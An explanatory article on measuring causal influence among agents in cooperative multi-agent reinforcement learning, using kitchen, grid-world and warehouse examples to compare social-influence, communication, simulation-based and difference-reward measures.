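# Measuring causal influence between agents to explain how a team coordinates

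## What does it mean for one agent to influence another?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each program, called an *agent*, observes a situation, chooses an action and, over many attempts, comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) mentions self-driving vehicles, traffic signals and factories as settings where such agents would have to coordinate. What the agents learn is usually stored in the weights of neural networks, so there is no written plan a person could read to find out how the team works. One way to find out is to measure an agent's *causal influence*, which is how much its teammates' behaviour or the team's result would have changed if it had acted differently.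 The aim is to learn which agents lead, which follow and which contribute nothing.

### A team with one reward

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out part by part. At each step the environment is in some *state*, for example the positions of all the robots and doors in a building. An agent need not see the whole state. It receives an *observation* and can remember the history of what it has observed and done. Its *policy*, written $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a_i$ after each history $h_i$. All the agents act at once, the environment moves to a new state, and the team receives a single reward. The recorded sequence of states and actions in one run is a *trajectory*, and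 the total reward in the run is the *team return*,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a policy at some point in a run is the return that the team can expect from there on.

In this model, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, each conditional on that agent's own history. So an action cannot affect what a teammate does in the same step. It can only change the state, which changes the teammate's next observation and then the probabilities given by the teammate's policy. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had to let some agents choose first and show their choices to the others in order to measure influence within a single step.

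A shared reward doesn't show what each agent contributed. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* points out that if one agent does something useful while its teammate gets in the way, both still receive the same reward. This makes it harder for the agents to learn, as well as for an observer to judge them. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team that trains on goals scored. One player becomes the better shot. The team then does worse on average whenever the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting. In their own experiments, training both agents as if they were one produced teams with one active member and one "lazy" one. Such a team may still collect some reward, so an observer who saw only the return could not tell that one agent had stopped contributing.

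A full trajectory holds more information, but often not enough. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl et al., 2025) describes a small grid on which two agents must both reach a star to earn a shared reward. A locked cell blocks one of the routes. When the first agent steps on a key, the lock opens, and the second agent's policy shifts probability from moving down to moving left, through the gap. The first agent's influence is clear in this case. If a third agent stood next to the lock, free to step into the gap as soon as it opened, two agents would have changed the second agent's situation in the same step. The states before and after would not show how much each of them contributed to the second agent's decision.

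### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

"Ana influences Ben" can mean several things, and a kitchen is enough to separate them. Ana and Ben cook in a small restaurant. Ana boils the pasta and Ben makes the sauce. At any given moment there is an even chance that an order for pasta is waiting. With an order waiting, Ana puts pasta on nine times in ten, and without one she does so one time in ten, in anticipation. Ben looks at the orders too, but he also glances at Ana. His chance of starting the sauce is:

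| | Ana puts pasta on | Ana does not |
|---|---|---|
| Order waiting | 90% | 60% |
| No order | 40% | 10% |

The owner, who keeps a record but never looks at the orders, finds that Ben starts the sauce 85% of the time when Ana has put pasta on and 15% of the time when she has not. This 70-point gap is a *correlation*, and most of it comes from the orders rather than from Ana's influence on Ben. The orders affect both cooks, so they are a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two agents' actions correlate whether or not either agent affects the other. If Ben never glanced at Ana and behaved as in the right-hand column, the orders alone would still produce a gap of 40 points.

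To find Ana's own effect on Ben, the owner could flip a coin to decide whether she puts pasta on, regardless of the orders. This is an *intervention*, which means someone sets the action from outside instead of leaving it to the agent's policy. Ben would start the sauce 65% of the time when the coin tells Ana to put pasta on and 35% of the time when it does not, so her action raises the probability that he starts the sauce by 30 percentage points on average.

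Last Tuesday, an order was waiting, Ana put pasta on, and Ben started the sauce. We can't tell from either figure whether he would have started it anyway, because both are averages over many evenings. That question is about a *counterfactual*, what would have happened in one particular run had one thing been different.

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) arranges the three kinds of question in a hierarchy. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) calls its levels seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing corresponds to $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that one has observed $x$. Doing corresponds to $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of $y$ when one sets $x$. Imagining corresponds to $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $y$ would have occurred under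 $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ in fact occurred. If one can answer counterfactual questions with a model, one can answer the other two kinds with it as well. But passive records alone, however many, cannot establish the effect of an intervention, and controlled trials alone cannot establish a counterfactual. Pearl's reason for the second limit is that nobody can go back to patients who took a drug and observe what would have happened without it. This is less of an obstacle with simulated agents, because whoever owns the simulator can often return it to a saved state. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning, which fits predictions to recorded data, on the level of seeing. An observer who trains a network to predict Ben's actions from Ana's and treats its accuracy as influence has therefore measured the 70-point association rather than the 30-point effect.

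### Computing what would have happened

The tool for Tuesday's question is a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and a random noise term. Write $O$, $A$ and $B$ for the order, Ana's action and Ben's, each equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if not. Let $U_O$, $U_A$ and $U_B$ be independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The kitchen is then

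$$O = 1 \text{ if } U_O < 0.5$$
$$A = 1 \text{ if } U_A < 0.1 + 0.8\,O$$
$$B = 1 \text{ if } U_B < 0.1 + 0.5\,O + 0.3\,A$$

and each variable is 0 otherwise. The last line reproduces the table. $U_B$ stands for everything about Ben that the model leaves out, such as his mood or how much sauce he has left over, and a low value means that he was inclined to start. An intervention on Ana deletes the second line and puts a constant in its place, while the other lines stay as they are.

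A counterfactual takes three steps, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats them as the definition of the term:

1. *Infer the noise* (abduction). On Tuesday $O$, $A$ and $B$ were all 1. Ben's threshold was 0.9 and he started the sauce, so $U_B$ lay somewhere between 0 and 0.9.
2. *Change the action.* Replace Ana's equation with $A = 0$.
3. *Recompute* (prediction). Ben's threshold falls to 0.6. A number spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 lies below 0.6 two times in three.

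So Ben would probably have started the sauce anyway, and the chance that Ana's action made the difference on Tuesday is one in three.

Skipping the first step changes the answer. The table gives Ben a 60% chance of starting when an order is waiting and Ana does nothing, so the chance that he doesn't start is 40%. That figure is correct for evenings with an order in general, but too high for Tuesday, because Ben did start that evening, which is evidence that he was in the mood to. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) gives the general rule: if nothing is inferred about the noise and only the action is changed, the procedure answers an interventional question.

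The first step is a problem because it depends on exactly how noise enters the equations. A different Ben might have one random number for the case where Ana puts pasta on and a separate, independent one for the case where she does not. The table and the results of every coin-flip experiment would stay the same. But what this Ben did on Tuesday would give us no information about what he would have done if Ana had acted differently, so the answer for him would be 40% instead of 33%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* makes the general point that two models can have the same graph and agree on all interventions but still disagree about counterfactuals. A unique answer requires further assumptions about the noise.

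The same construction carries over to a team of learning agents. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, write it, for agents that all see the full state, as

$$S_t = f(S_{t-1}, \mathbf{A}_{t-1}, U^{S_t}), \qquad A_{i,t} = f(S_t, U^{A_{i,t}}),$$

with a separate function $f$ for each variable. Each state follows from the previous state, the previous joint action and some noise. Each agent's action follows from the current state and noise of its own, so that the second equation is simply the agent's policy with its dice made explicit. To ask about one action, replace its equation with a constant and recompute everything downstream.

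Papers in this field use "counterfactual" more loosely than the three steps suggest. Jaques and colleagues take a recorded moment, swap one agent's action for others it might have taken, and compute how the teammate's action probabilities shift. They call this counterfactual reasoning because it conditions on the particular situation, and they say it doesn't require inferring noise, since they built all the networks and can store every input. That is reasonable, but in Ben's case the method only compares his 90% with his 60%, before chance determines what he does. By the rule above, this is an intervention in one recorded situation. It doesn't determine whether Ben, who did start the sauce, would have left it alone if his teammate had acted differently. For many purposes the looser quantity is good enough, and it is much easier to compute.

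### The choices behind every measure

Measuring influence requires choosing whose action to change, what to replace it with, whether to let teammates respond, and which result to examine. Different choices can give very different scores for the same event.

Measuring influence usually involves changing one agent's action at one step, though the change could also cover several agents together or everything an agent does in a run. Changing a single action helps show which moment mattered, but it can miss an agent whose behaviour over a whole run matters a great deal even though each action matters little.

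The measured influence of an action can depend heavily on the *baseline action*, which is what replaces the real action in the comparison. When an order is waiting, Ben has a 90% chance of starting if Ana puts pasta on and a 60% chance if she doesn't, so compared with not putting pasta on, her action adds 30 points. Jaques and colleagues instead use the average over the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely each was. Ana puts pasta on nine times in ten when there is an order, so Ben's average chance is already 87%, and her action adds only 3 points. Both numbers are correct, but the averaged baseline gives low scores to predictable actions, however much a teammate relies on them, and an observer who did not know this might conclude that Ana hardly matters. Selmonaj and colleagues avoid choosing an alternative action by comparing the situation just before the agent's move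 takes effect with the situation just after.

The effect of changing an agent's action also depends on whether the other agents can respond. If Ana had not cooked the pasta on Tuesday and Ben had still done what he really did, the kitchen would have ended up with sauce and no pasta. If Ben can respond, he holds back one time in three. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), which deals with programs that generate video of what follows a driving manoeuvre, defines its target as the outcome of a different manoeuvre in the same realized world, with the other agents moving as they did. This isolates the effect of the driver's own action but excludes any influence that passes through other people's reactions.

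Triantafyllou and colleagues show what happens when the others do react. In their example, an AI system suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. The system suggested one treatment and the patient did badly. Suppose the calculation shows that another suggestion would have made a good outcome much more likely. The other treatment may be better, or the clinician may have been going to override that suggestion, in which case the benefit came from the clinician. An effect measured with everyone free to respond doesn't distinguish these two cases, and the difference matters to anyone trying to hold the system to account.

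The last choice is the endpoint, which can be a teammate's action, the reward that the teammate can expect, or the result for the whole team. A change in one may not change the others. In the grid with the star, Selmonaj and colleagues note that a key might instead open cells that lead nowhere useful, giving the second agent more moves without bringing it closer to its goal. Jaques and colleagues likewise concede that an agent may influence another in ways that are not cooperative. An agent can also deserve credit that no outcome shows. If both agents move at once, and the second has already gone down when the lock opens, Selmonaj and colleagues would still credit the first for its intention to open the path. They therefore look at the teammate's policy rather than the move it happened to make.

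Which endpoint to use depends on what the observer wants to learn. To find out who leads and who follows, the observer can measure influence on teammates' actions in both directions, since Ana may influence Ben far more than he influences her. Free-riding means sharing in the team's reward while contributing little of what one could. To detect it, the observer needs to measure influence on the team's result, using a baseline that includes the better actions open to the idle agent. The weaker footballer who stopped shooting would score close to zero on most measures of influence, but whether it was free-riding depends on whether it could have done anything more useful.

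## How much did an agent's action change what a teammate did?

An agent can affect a teammate most quickly by changing the teammate's next action. Jaques and colleagues call their measure of this effect *social influence*. They designed it for training, where agents received extra reward for actions that changed what the others did, on the theory that agents who affect each other will learn to coordinate. After training, they used the scores to identify moments when one agent had affected another. An observer needs the measure for this second purpose, and a measure that works well as a reward may not describe a team well.

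### Computing the score

Suppose that agent A acts first and agent B sees what A did. The score for A's action $a$ at one step takes four calculations:

1. Run B's policy with A's real action as input. This gives the probabilities $p(b \mid a, s)$ of B's possible actions $b$, where $s$ is everything else that B has to go on.
2. Replace $a$ with each action $\tilde a$ that A might have taken, and run B's policy again each time.
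3. Average the results, weighting each alternative by how likely A was to choose it: $p(b \mid s) = \sum_{\tilde a} p(b \mid \tilde a, s)\, p(\tilde a \mid s)$. These are the probabilities that someone would assign to B's actions without knowing what A had done.
4. Compare the two sets of probabilities with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

$$c(a) = \sum_b p(b \mid a, s)\, \ln \frac{p(b \mid a, s)}{p(b \mid s)}.$$

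The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. If A has several teammates, its score is the sum of the scores for each teammate. $s$ must include B's memory, since otherwise the effect of an earlier event could be mistaken for A's influence. During training, each influencing agent received a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and this score.

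Averaging the score $c(a)$ over A's actions, weighted by their probabilities, gives the *mutual information* between A's action and B's action in that situation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is the same in both directions and is a single value for the pair of agents. Jaques and colleagues preferred $c(a)$ for training because it is calculated for each action, so it identifies which of A's actions had the effect.

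They also tried other measures for comparing the probabilities and report that the method worked with all of them. One of these, pointwise mutual information, uses only the action B happened to take. It is $\ln\,[p(b \mid a, s)/p(b \mid s)]$, which is negative if A's action made B's choice less likely. In the first of their three experiments, the best settings used this measure in one game and Jensen-Shannon divergence in the other. An observer therefore can't compare influence scores from two teams without checking that the same formula produced both.

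### A copying teammate

Suppose that A and B each go left or right, and B copies A nine times in ten. If A chooses each side half the time, B's average chance of going left is 50%. When A goes left, B's chance is 90%, so the score is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

Suppose instead that A goes left 99% of the time. B still copies A 90% of the time, but its average chance of going left is now $0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 89.2\%$. A going left raises that chance only to 90%, so the score for "left" falls to about 0.0003, roughly a thousandth of what it was.

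| | A goes left 50% of the time | A goes left 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| B's chance of left after A goes left | 90% | 90% |
| B's chance of left on average | 50% | 89.2% |
| Score when A goes left | 0.368 | 0.0003 |
| Score when A goes right | 0.368 | 1.69 |
| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0.017 |

B follows the same rule in both columns, but the baseline already includes A's habits, as it did with Ana and the pasta. This is reasonable in a training reward, because an agent that always does the same thing gives its teammates no information, and the score pushes it towards varied actions that others can use. But if A always went left, its score would be exactly zero, even though B would go right nine times in ten if A ever went right. Policies often become more predictable during training, so the scores between two agents may shrink while the dependence between them stays the same.

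One remedy is to give every alternative action the same weight. "Left" then scores 0.368 whatever A's habits are, but the score counts actions that A would never take. Another is to look for the mix of actions that would give A the most influence. *Empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent could affect the future, works this way. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) define it as the largest mutual information between an agent's actions and a later state, over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. They apply it to an agent's control over its own future and treat the other agents' actions as interference, but they note that it could in principle measure influence over others. In the copying example the maximum is again 0.368 nats, which A reaches by choosing each side half the time. This is the influence A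 could have, even if A never uses it.

A third option is to compare A's action with one specific alternative. B goes left 90% of the time after A goes left and 10% of the time after A goes right, a divergence of 1.76 nats. A going left can therefore score 0.0003, 0.368 or 1.76, depending on the baseline. To show how B depends on A, it is better to report B's probabilities under each of A's actions, before any averaging, along with how often A takes each action.

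### What the agents learned to do

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games with five agents each. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and they can't pick apples while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster where more apples remain, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Each agent earns one point for every apple it collects and shares no reward with the others, so it can gain in the short run at their expense. They measured success by the total number of apples all five agents collected in a game.

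In the first experiment some agents received the influence reward and the rest did not. The comparison included agents that could see each other's actions but earned nothing for influence, which separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the extra information. Seeing the actions helped, and the influence reward helped more. In the second experiment the agents influenced each other through messages. In the third, each agent trained a network to predict what the others would do next and used those predictions, instead of the others' real policies, to calculate its own influence. The final collective rewards were:

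| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agents | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalizes unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from predicted responses | 392 | 588 |

Each version of the influence reward beat ordinary learning in both games, but only three of the six results were better than the earlier method's. For the learning curves, Jaques and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds at the best settings they had found. They also discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because the apples lasted longer with one fewer picker, which made the totals misleadingly high.

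For an observer, the more interesting result is that an agent can score high on influence by using its own movements as a signal. In one version of Cleanup, a single agent, coloured purple, received the influence reward. It learned to walk only when it was going after an apple and to stand still the rest of the time, while the others wandered about waiting for apples to appear. At one high-scoring moment, the purple agent set off towards an apple that a yellow agent could not see. The yellow agent's action probabilities shifted because the purple agent's movement meant an apple was nearby. At another, an agent that had been cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown yet because the purple agent had not headed for the apple patch. Jaques and colleagues found these examples by looking through runs of successful agents, so they show what influence can consist of, but not how often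 it takes this form.

This case also shows that the weights in step 3 depend on whose knowledge one uses. The formula uses the probabilities of A's actions given what B knows. The yellow agent couldn't see the apple, so the purple agent's move was hard to predict from the yellow agent's view and scored highly. If the weights were based on the purple agent's view, which includes the apple, the move would be close to certain and would score close to zero, just like "left" from an A that nearly always goes left.

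Jaques and colleagues checked the measure with a simpler test, in which the right answer was obvious in advance. One agent was trapped in a box, and the other could open the box or ignore it and eat from an endless supply of apples. Ordinary agents never opened the box after training, but agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. In the run that the paper plots, the influence score jumps at the step when the box opens, as expected.

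The third experiment matters to observers who can't run the agents' policies and have to predict their responses instead. Errors in the predictions become errors in the influence scores. Jaques and colleagues reduced these errors by granting the reward only when the teammate was in view, because predictions were more accurate then. An observer who did the same would miss any influence on a teammate out of view.

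### Messages that nobody heeds

Agents can also influence each other by sending messages. In the second experiment, each agent sent one symbol per step, and all the others received it at the next step. The symbols didn't affect the apples or the river, so they could matter only if another agent responded to them.

An agent's messages can be informative without influencing its teammate. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling* from *positive listening*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour, compared with receiving an empty message. When Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple games with a message channel, they found a case in which an agent's messages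 gave information about its next action but had no effect on the other agent. The signalling was a by-product of the task and of how the agent's network produced its outputs. A person reading the messages would have seen what looked like an agent announcing its plans, but this was not how the pair coordinated.

Lowe and colleagues found that most of the measures then in use detect only signalling. *Speaker consistency*, for example, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action, so it doesn't measure the message's effect on the listener. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, also notes that the receiver may be ignoring a message, however informative it is.

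*Instantaneous coordination* is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's next action, calculated from how often each message and action occur together. It can miss influence, as Lowe and colleagues show with a game whose payoffs change at random every round. One player always announces truthfully what it will do, and the other chooses the best reply. The second player relies completely on the announcement, but the best reply also depends on that round's payoffs, so over many rounds it follows each announcement with each of its two actions equally often. The pooled counts therefore show no relation between message and action, and the measure is zero on average.

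Lowe and colleagues solve this by holding each test game fixed and changing only the message. They feed the listener every message the sender could have sent and record the listener's action probabilities each time. They then calculate the mutual information between message and action for each game and average over games. They call the result the *causal influence of communication*. It is a version of the measure that Jaques and colleagues developed at the same time, applied to messages.

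The survey describes a high value of this measure as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. It is sufficient, but probably not necessary if each message is weighted by how likely the sender is to send it, as in Lowe and colleagues' procedure. If the sender almost always sends the same symbol, the measure will be close to zero even if the listener would respond immediately to any other symbol. The copying example has the same problem, with moves instead of messages. Positive listening is also easy to satisfy, since one message that changes the listener's behaviour in one situation is enough. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version.

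In the experiment by Jaques and colleagues, ordinary agents' messages had almost no relation to what the listeners did next. Messages from agents trained to influence each other did, but only when the analysis was limited to steps on which influence was at least as high as its average. An agent's influence exceeded its own average on fewer than 10% of steps. Because listeners ignored most messages and responded to a few, summarizing a run with one average per pair of agents can make a channel look unimportant even when it determined what happened at a handful of moments.

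Jaques and colleagues then asked whether being influenced was good for the listener. They sampled 100 combinations of settings and random seeds and compared how much agents were influenced with how much reward they earned. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They take this as evidence that the messages contained useful information, but the correlations don't establish it. Agents learned better under some combinations than others, and good learning could produce both more responsive listeners and more apples, which would make it a confounder, like the orders in the kitchen. To test whether heeding messages raised an agent's reward, one could scramble the messages to a trained agent and measure how much its reward fell.

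They also give a theoretical reason to expect messages to be useful. Nothing forces a listener to respond, and its behaviour is trained only on the reward from the environment, so it should learn to respond only to messages that help it. The argument has limits, which they partly acknowledge. It assumes that agents meet repeatedly, so that a sender who misleads others loses its influence. It also assumes that the listener has finished learning, since one still learning may react to noise. And in games like these, a message that helps the listener may hurt the group, for instance by leading a greedy agent to the last apples.

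Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning*, object that a change in a listener's action probabilities does not necessarily mean better communication. They score a message $m$ by the team reward one can expect after it:

$$Q(m) = \sum_{u} \pi(u \mid m)\, Q(s, u),$$

where $u$ is a combination of actions by all the agents, $\pi(u \mid m)$ is the probability that they choose it after receiving the message, and $Q(s,u)$ is the expected return if they do. They then subtract the average of $Q$ over the messages the sender might have sent. A message that makes listeners switch between two equally good actions gets a score of zero, though its influence on their behaviour could be large. The price is that somebody has to estimate the value of every combination of actions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of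 agents, so Vanneste and colleagues also propose estimating the sum from samples.

### Changing a teammate's situation

An agent can help a teammate without changing what the teammate tries to do. Imagine someone pushing at a locked door while a colleague in another room looks for the button that opens it. The person pushes either way, but gets through only if the colleague presses the button. A measure based only on the teammate's action probabilities will show no influence from the button press.

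Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, therefore look at the teammate's next state. Their test task is a maze with two rooms, a door between them, and a switch on each side. The door is open only while an agent stands on a switch, and the agents earn a reward only when both have reached the far room. So one has to hold the door open for the other, who then has to do the same from the far side. For agent 1's influence on agent 2 at one step, they use

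$$\ln \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)},$$

where $s_2'$ is agent 2's next state. The top line predicts that state from what both agents are doing, and the bottom line predicts it from agent 2 alone. Averaged over a run, this closely resembles transfer entropy, a measure of how much one recorded series helps to predict another.

Suppose agent 1 is on the switch only 1% of the time when agent 2 walks into the doorway. If agent 1 is there now, agent 2 is certain to get through, compared with a 1% chance on average, so the score is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. If the agents later learn the task and agent 1 is on the switch 99% of the time, the same help scores about 0.01 nats, because the baseline again includes agent 1's habits. The score draws agents to rare interactions and fades once those become routine, which suits Wang and colleagues because they use it to encourage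 exploration. But an observer who used it to study a well-trained team would find that help at the switch scores near zero, even though the team depends on it.

A door can also lead nowhere useful. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues define a second score, the *value of interaction*, which measures how much agent 1 changes the reward agent 2 can expect. Apart from any change in agent 2's immediate reward, it equals

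$$\gamma \left(1 - \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}\right) V_2(s'),$$

where $V_2(s')$ is the value to agent 2 of the state that follows. In the example with the rarely used switch, the bracket is $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$, so agent 1 gets nearly the full value of what lies behind the door. If nothing lies behind it, the score is close to zero.

They tested the difference in a second maze, where three doors led to three rooms and only one room had a reward. A switch outside opened all the doors, and a switch in each room opened that room's door. Of the six pairs of a switch and a door, only two mattered for reaching the reward. After 7,400 rounds of training, the information-based score still didn't distinguish between the three doors, while the value-based score clearly singled out the two useful pairs. The value-based score was noisy early in training because the value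 in these experiments includes a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, so an empty room looks valuable until the agents have explored it. The information-based score worked better where every interaction led towards the reward, partly because it didn't depend on the agents first learning the value of each place.

### Comparing simulated futures

An action may also take several steps to have any effect. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two predators chasing prey. One moves aside, which changes nothing for the other at the next step but gives it a clear path to a better position a few steps later. A measure that stops after one step would record no influence for the first predator. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which one predator gets in the other's way and forces it off course. This action has a lot of influence but hurts the team.

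The method uses a network trained to predict the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. To score an agent's action, it simulates what happens after the real action and after each of 64 alternatives. At the first step, only that agent's action differs between the simulations. After that, all the agents choose actions with their own policies in the simulated states, so teammates can respond to the change and to each other's responses. The main experiments simulate three steps. The method then measures how far each teammate's features, such as position, speed or health, differ between the real action's simulation and each alternative's, and averages these distances over alternatives, teammates and steps.

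The alternatives are drawn with equal probability from the available actions, excluding the real one where possible. This avoids the problem of the predictable A because the result no longer depends on the agent's usual behavior. But it can include actions no competent agent would choose, and an ordinary step may look influential when compared with walking into a wall.

To discourage harmful influence, Yu and colleagues multiply the score by a factor between 0 and 1, which they call a gate. It depends on whether the step went better or worse for the team than expected:

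$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the team's reward at this step and $V$ is the expected return from a state. The formula for the gate gives an average step a factor of one half, a step one standard deviation better than average about 0.73, and a step one standard deviation worse about 0.27. So the method reduces the reward for influence during bad steps without removing it entirely.

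This worked well as a training reward. In a predator-prey game, the final team return was 34.1 without an influence reward, 42.9 with the reward of Jaques and colleagues, 45.4 with a more recent one-step method called SCIC, and 57.6 with MAGIC. Across this and two other simple games, MAGIC's average gain over SCIC was 26.9%. That average includes a 36.4% gain in a game where the return rose only from −1.1 to −0.7, so the percentage makes a small change look large. On six battle scenarios in StarCraft II, the average win rate was 78.1% with SCIC and 86.0% with MAGIC, a relative gain of 10.1%. All these results are averages over five random seeds.

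The gate and the multi-step simulation both improved results. In the predator-prey game, the return fell to 47.3 without the gate and to 41.8 when the method simulated only one step. On three of the StarCraft maps, the win rate was 88.8% with the full method, 84.4% without the gate, 82.5% with one simulated step, and 75.6% with no influence reward.

Higher returns show that the score is useful for training, but they leave open whether it measures influence correctly. Yu and colleagues tested that separately. They checked how well the simulated differences distinguish actions that truly have large effects on teammates from actions that have small ones. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and higher values are better. On the same three maps, the results depended heavily on how far ahead the method looked:

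| Steps simulated | Accuracy in separating large from small effects | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 88.8% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 86.3% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 68.2% |

Short simulations miss delayed effects, and long ones accumulate prediction errors until the scores are useless. With ten-step simulations, the team did worse than with no influence reward. An observer who can run the real simulator from a saved state doesn't need the learned model and can avoid these prediction errors. Accuracy also depends on the number of alternatives. In the predator-prey game, it was 0.61 with four alternatives and 0.89 with 64.

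Randomness is harder to avoid. When Yu and colleagues added strong random noise to the movements in the predator-prey game, accuracy fell to 0.54 and MAGIC's advantage disappeared. More generally, if teammates' later actions are drawn afresh in each simulation, two futures will differ somewhat even if the agent's action made no difference, and the distance between them will look like influence. Yu and colleagues' bound on the error in their score assumes that the futures being compared share the same random events, or that there are none. The three-step calculation of a counterfactual infers the noise so that the action can be changed while the random events stay the same.

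The gate also can't show which agent helped. It uses one value for the whole team at each step, so if three agents do something useful while a fourth blocks a teammate, the fourth receives the same factor as the others and may get the largest bonus because its influence is large. Yu and colleagues tried a separate gate for each agent, based on how the team's expected return would change if that agent had acted differently. Training with separate gates gave slightly worse results, with a return of 55.9 instead of 57.6 in the predator-prey game, and they kept the shared gate. An observer who wants to know whether a particular agent's influence was good for the team would still need the calculation for each agent.

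## How much did an agent change the team's result?

An observer can also leave the teammates' reactions aside and measure an agent's effect on the team's result directly. The basic calculation takes the result the team achieved and subtracts the result it would have achieved with one agent's action replaced:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

Here $G$ is the team's result, $a_i$ is the agent's real action, $a_{-i}$ is everyone else's actions, and $c_i$ is the baseline action. $D_i$ is the *difference reward*. Like the influence reward, it began as a training signal. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer wanted to choose payoffs for large numbers of programs so that each program would serve a common goal by pursuing its own payoff. The difference reward does this because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so if another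 action would raise $D_i$, it would raise the team's result by the same amount.

The subtraction also removes much of the noise that other agents add to a shared reward, a problem that gets worse as the team grows. Tumer and Wolpert tested this in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* with agents that each controlled one faulty measuring device and decided whether to include it in a set. The goal was a set whose errors cancelled out. With 100 agents, those that learned from the team's result did worse than a simple search that kept any new set better than the best so far. Agents that learned from a version of the difference reward did best, and with 1,000 agents they beat the search by a factor of twenty.

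### One crate and three robots

Suppose three robots, B, C and D, work in a warehouse, and the team earns 1 if a crate reaches the loading bay and 0 if it doesn't. B delivers the crate. C stands by and would have delivered it if B had not. D does nothing, whatever happens.

If B does nothing instead of delivering the crate, and the other robots act as they did before, C still stands by, the crate stays where it is, and the result falls from 1 to 0. B's difference reward is therefore 1. C and D already did nothing in this run, so they both score 0.

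If we now remove B and let the others respond, C delivers the crate and the team still earns 1. Removing C or D doesn't lower the team's reward either, so all three robots score 0, even though a robot had to deliver the crate.

Holding the other robots fixed shows whose action produced the result in this run, which someone investigating the delivery would want to know. Someone deciding whether B can go in for repairs needs to let the others respond, which shows what the team would lose if a robot broke down. But C and D get the same score in both calculations, although C is a reserve and D is useless. B and C are *redundant*, meaning either can do the job without the other. The observer has to remove robots in pairs to discover this. The team still earns 1 without B and D, but it earns nothing without B and C.

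### What stands in for the missing agent

Comparing an agent's action with doing nothing can overstate or understate the action's value. A robot that stops in a doorway blocks everyone else, so almost any movement looks valuable by comparison. If the robot's job is to stand on a switch that keeps a door open, as in the maze of Wang and colleagues, doing nothing also keeps the door open, so the robot scores zero for essential work. Using a random action as the baseline avoids this second problem, but it can give the real action credit merely for not doing damage, as the random alternatives in MAGIC can.

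A more drastic option removes the agent's consequences along with its action. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* defines a "wonderful life utility", which resembles how much the result would change if the agent "had never existed". *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* computes one version by setting everything the agent affects to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. This takes little computation because nobody has to simulate how the other agents would have behaved, but for the same reason the imagined situation may be impossible.

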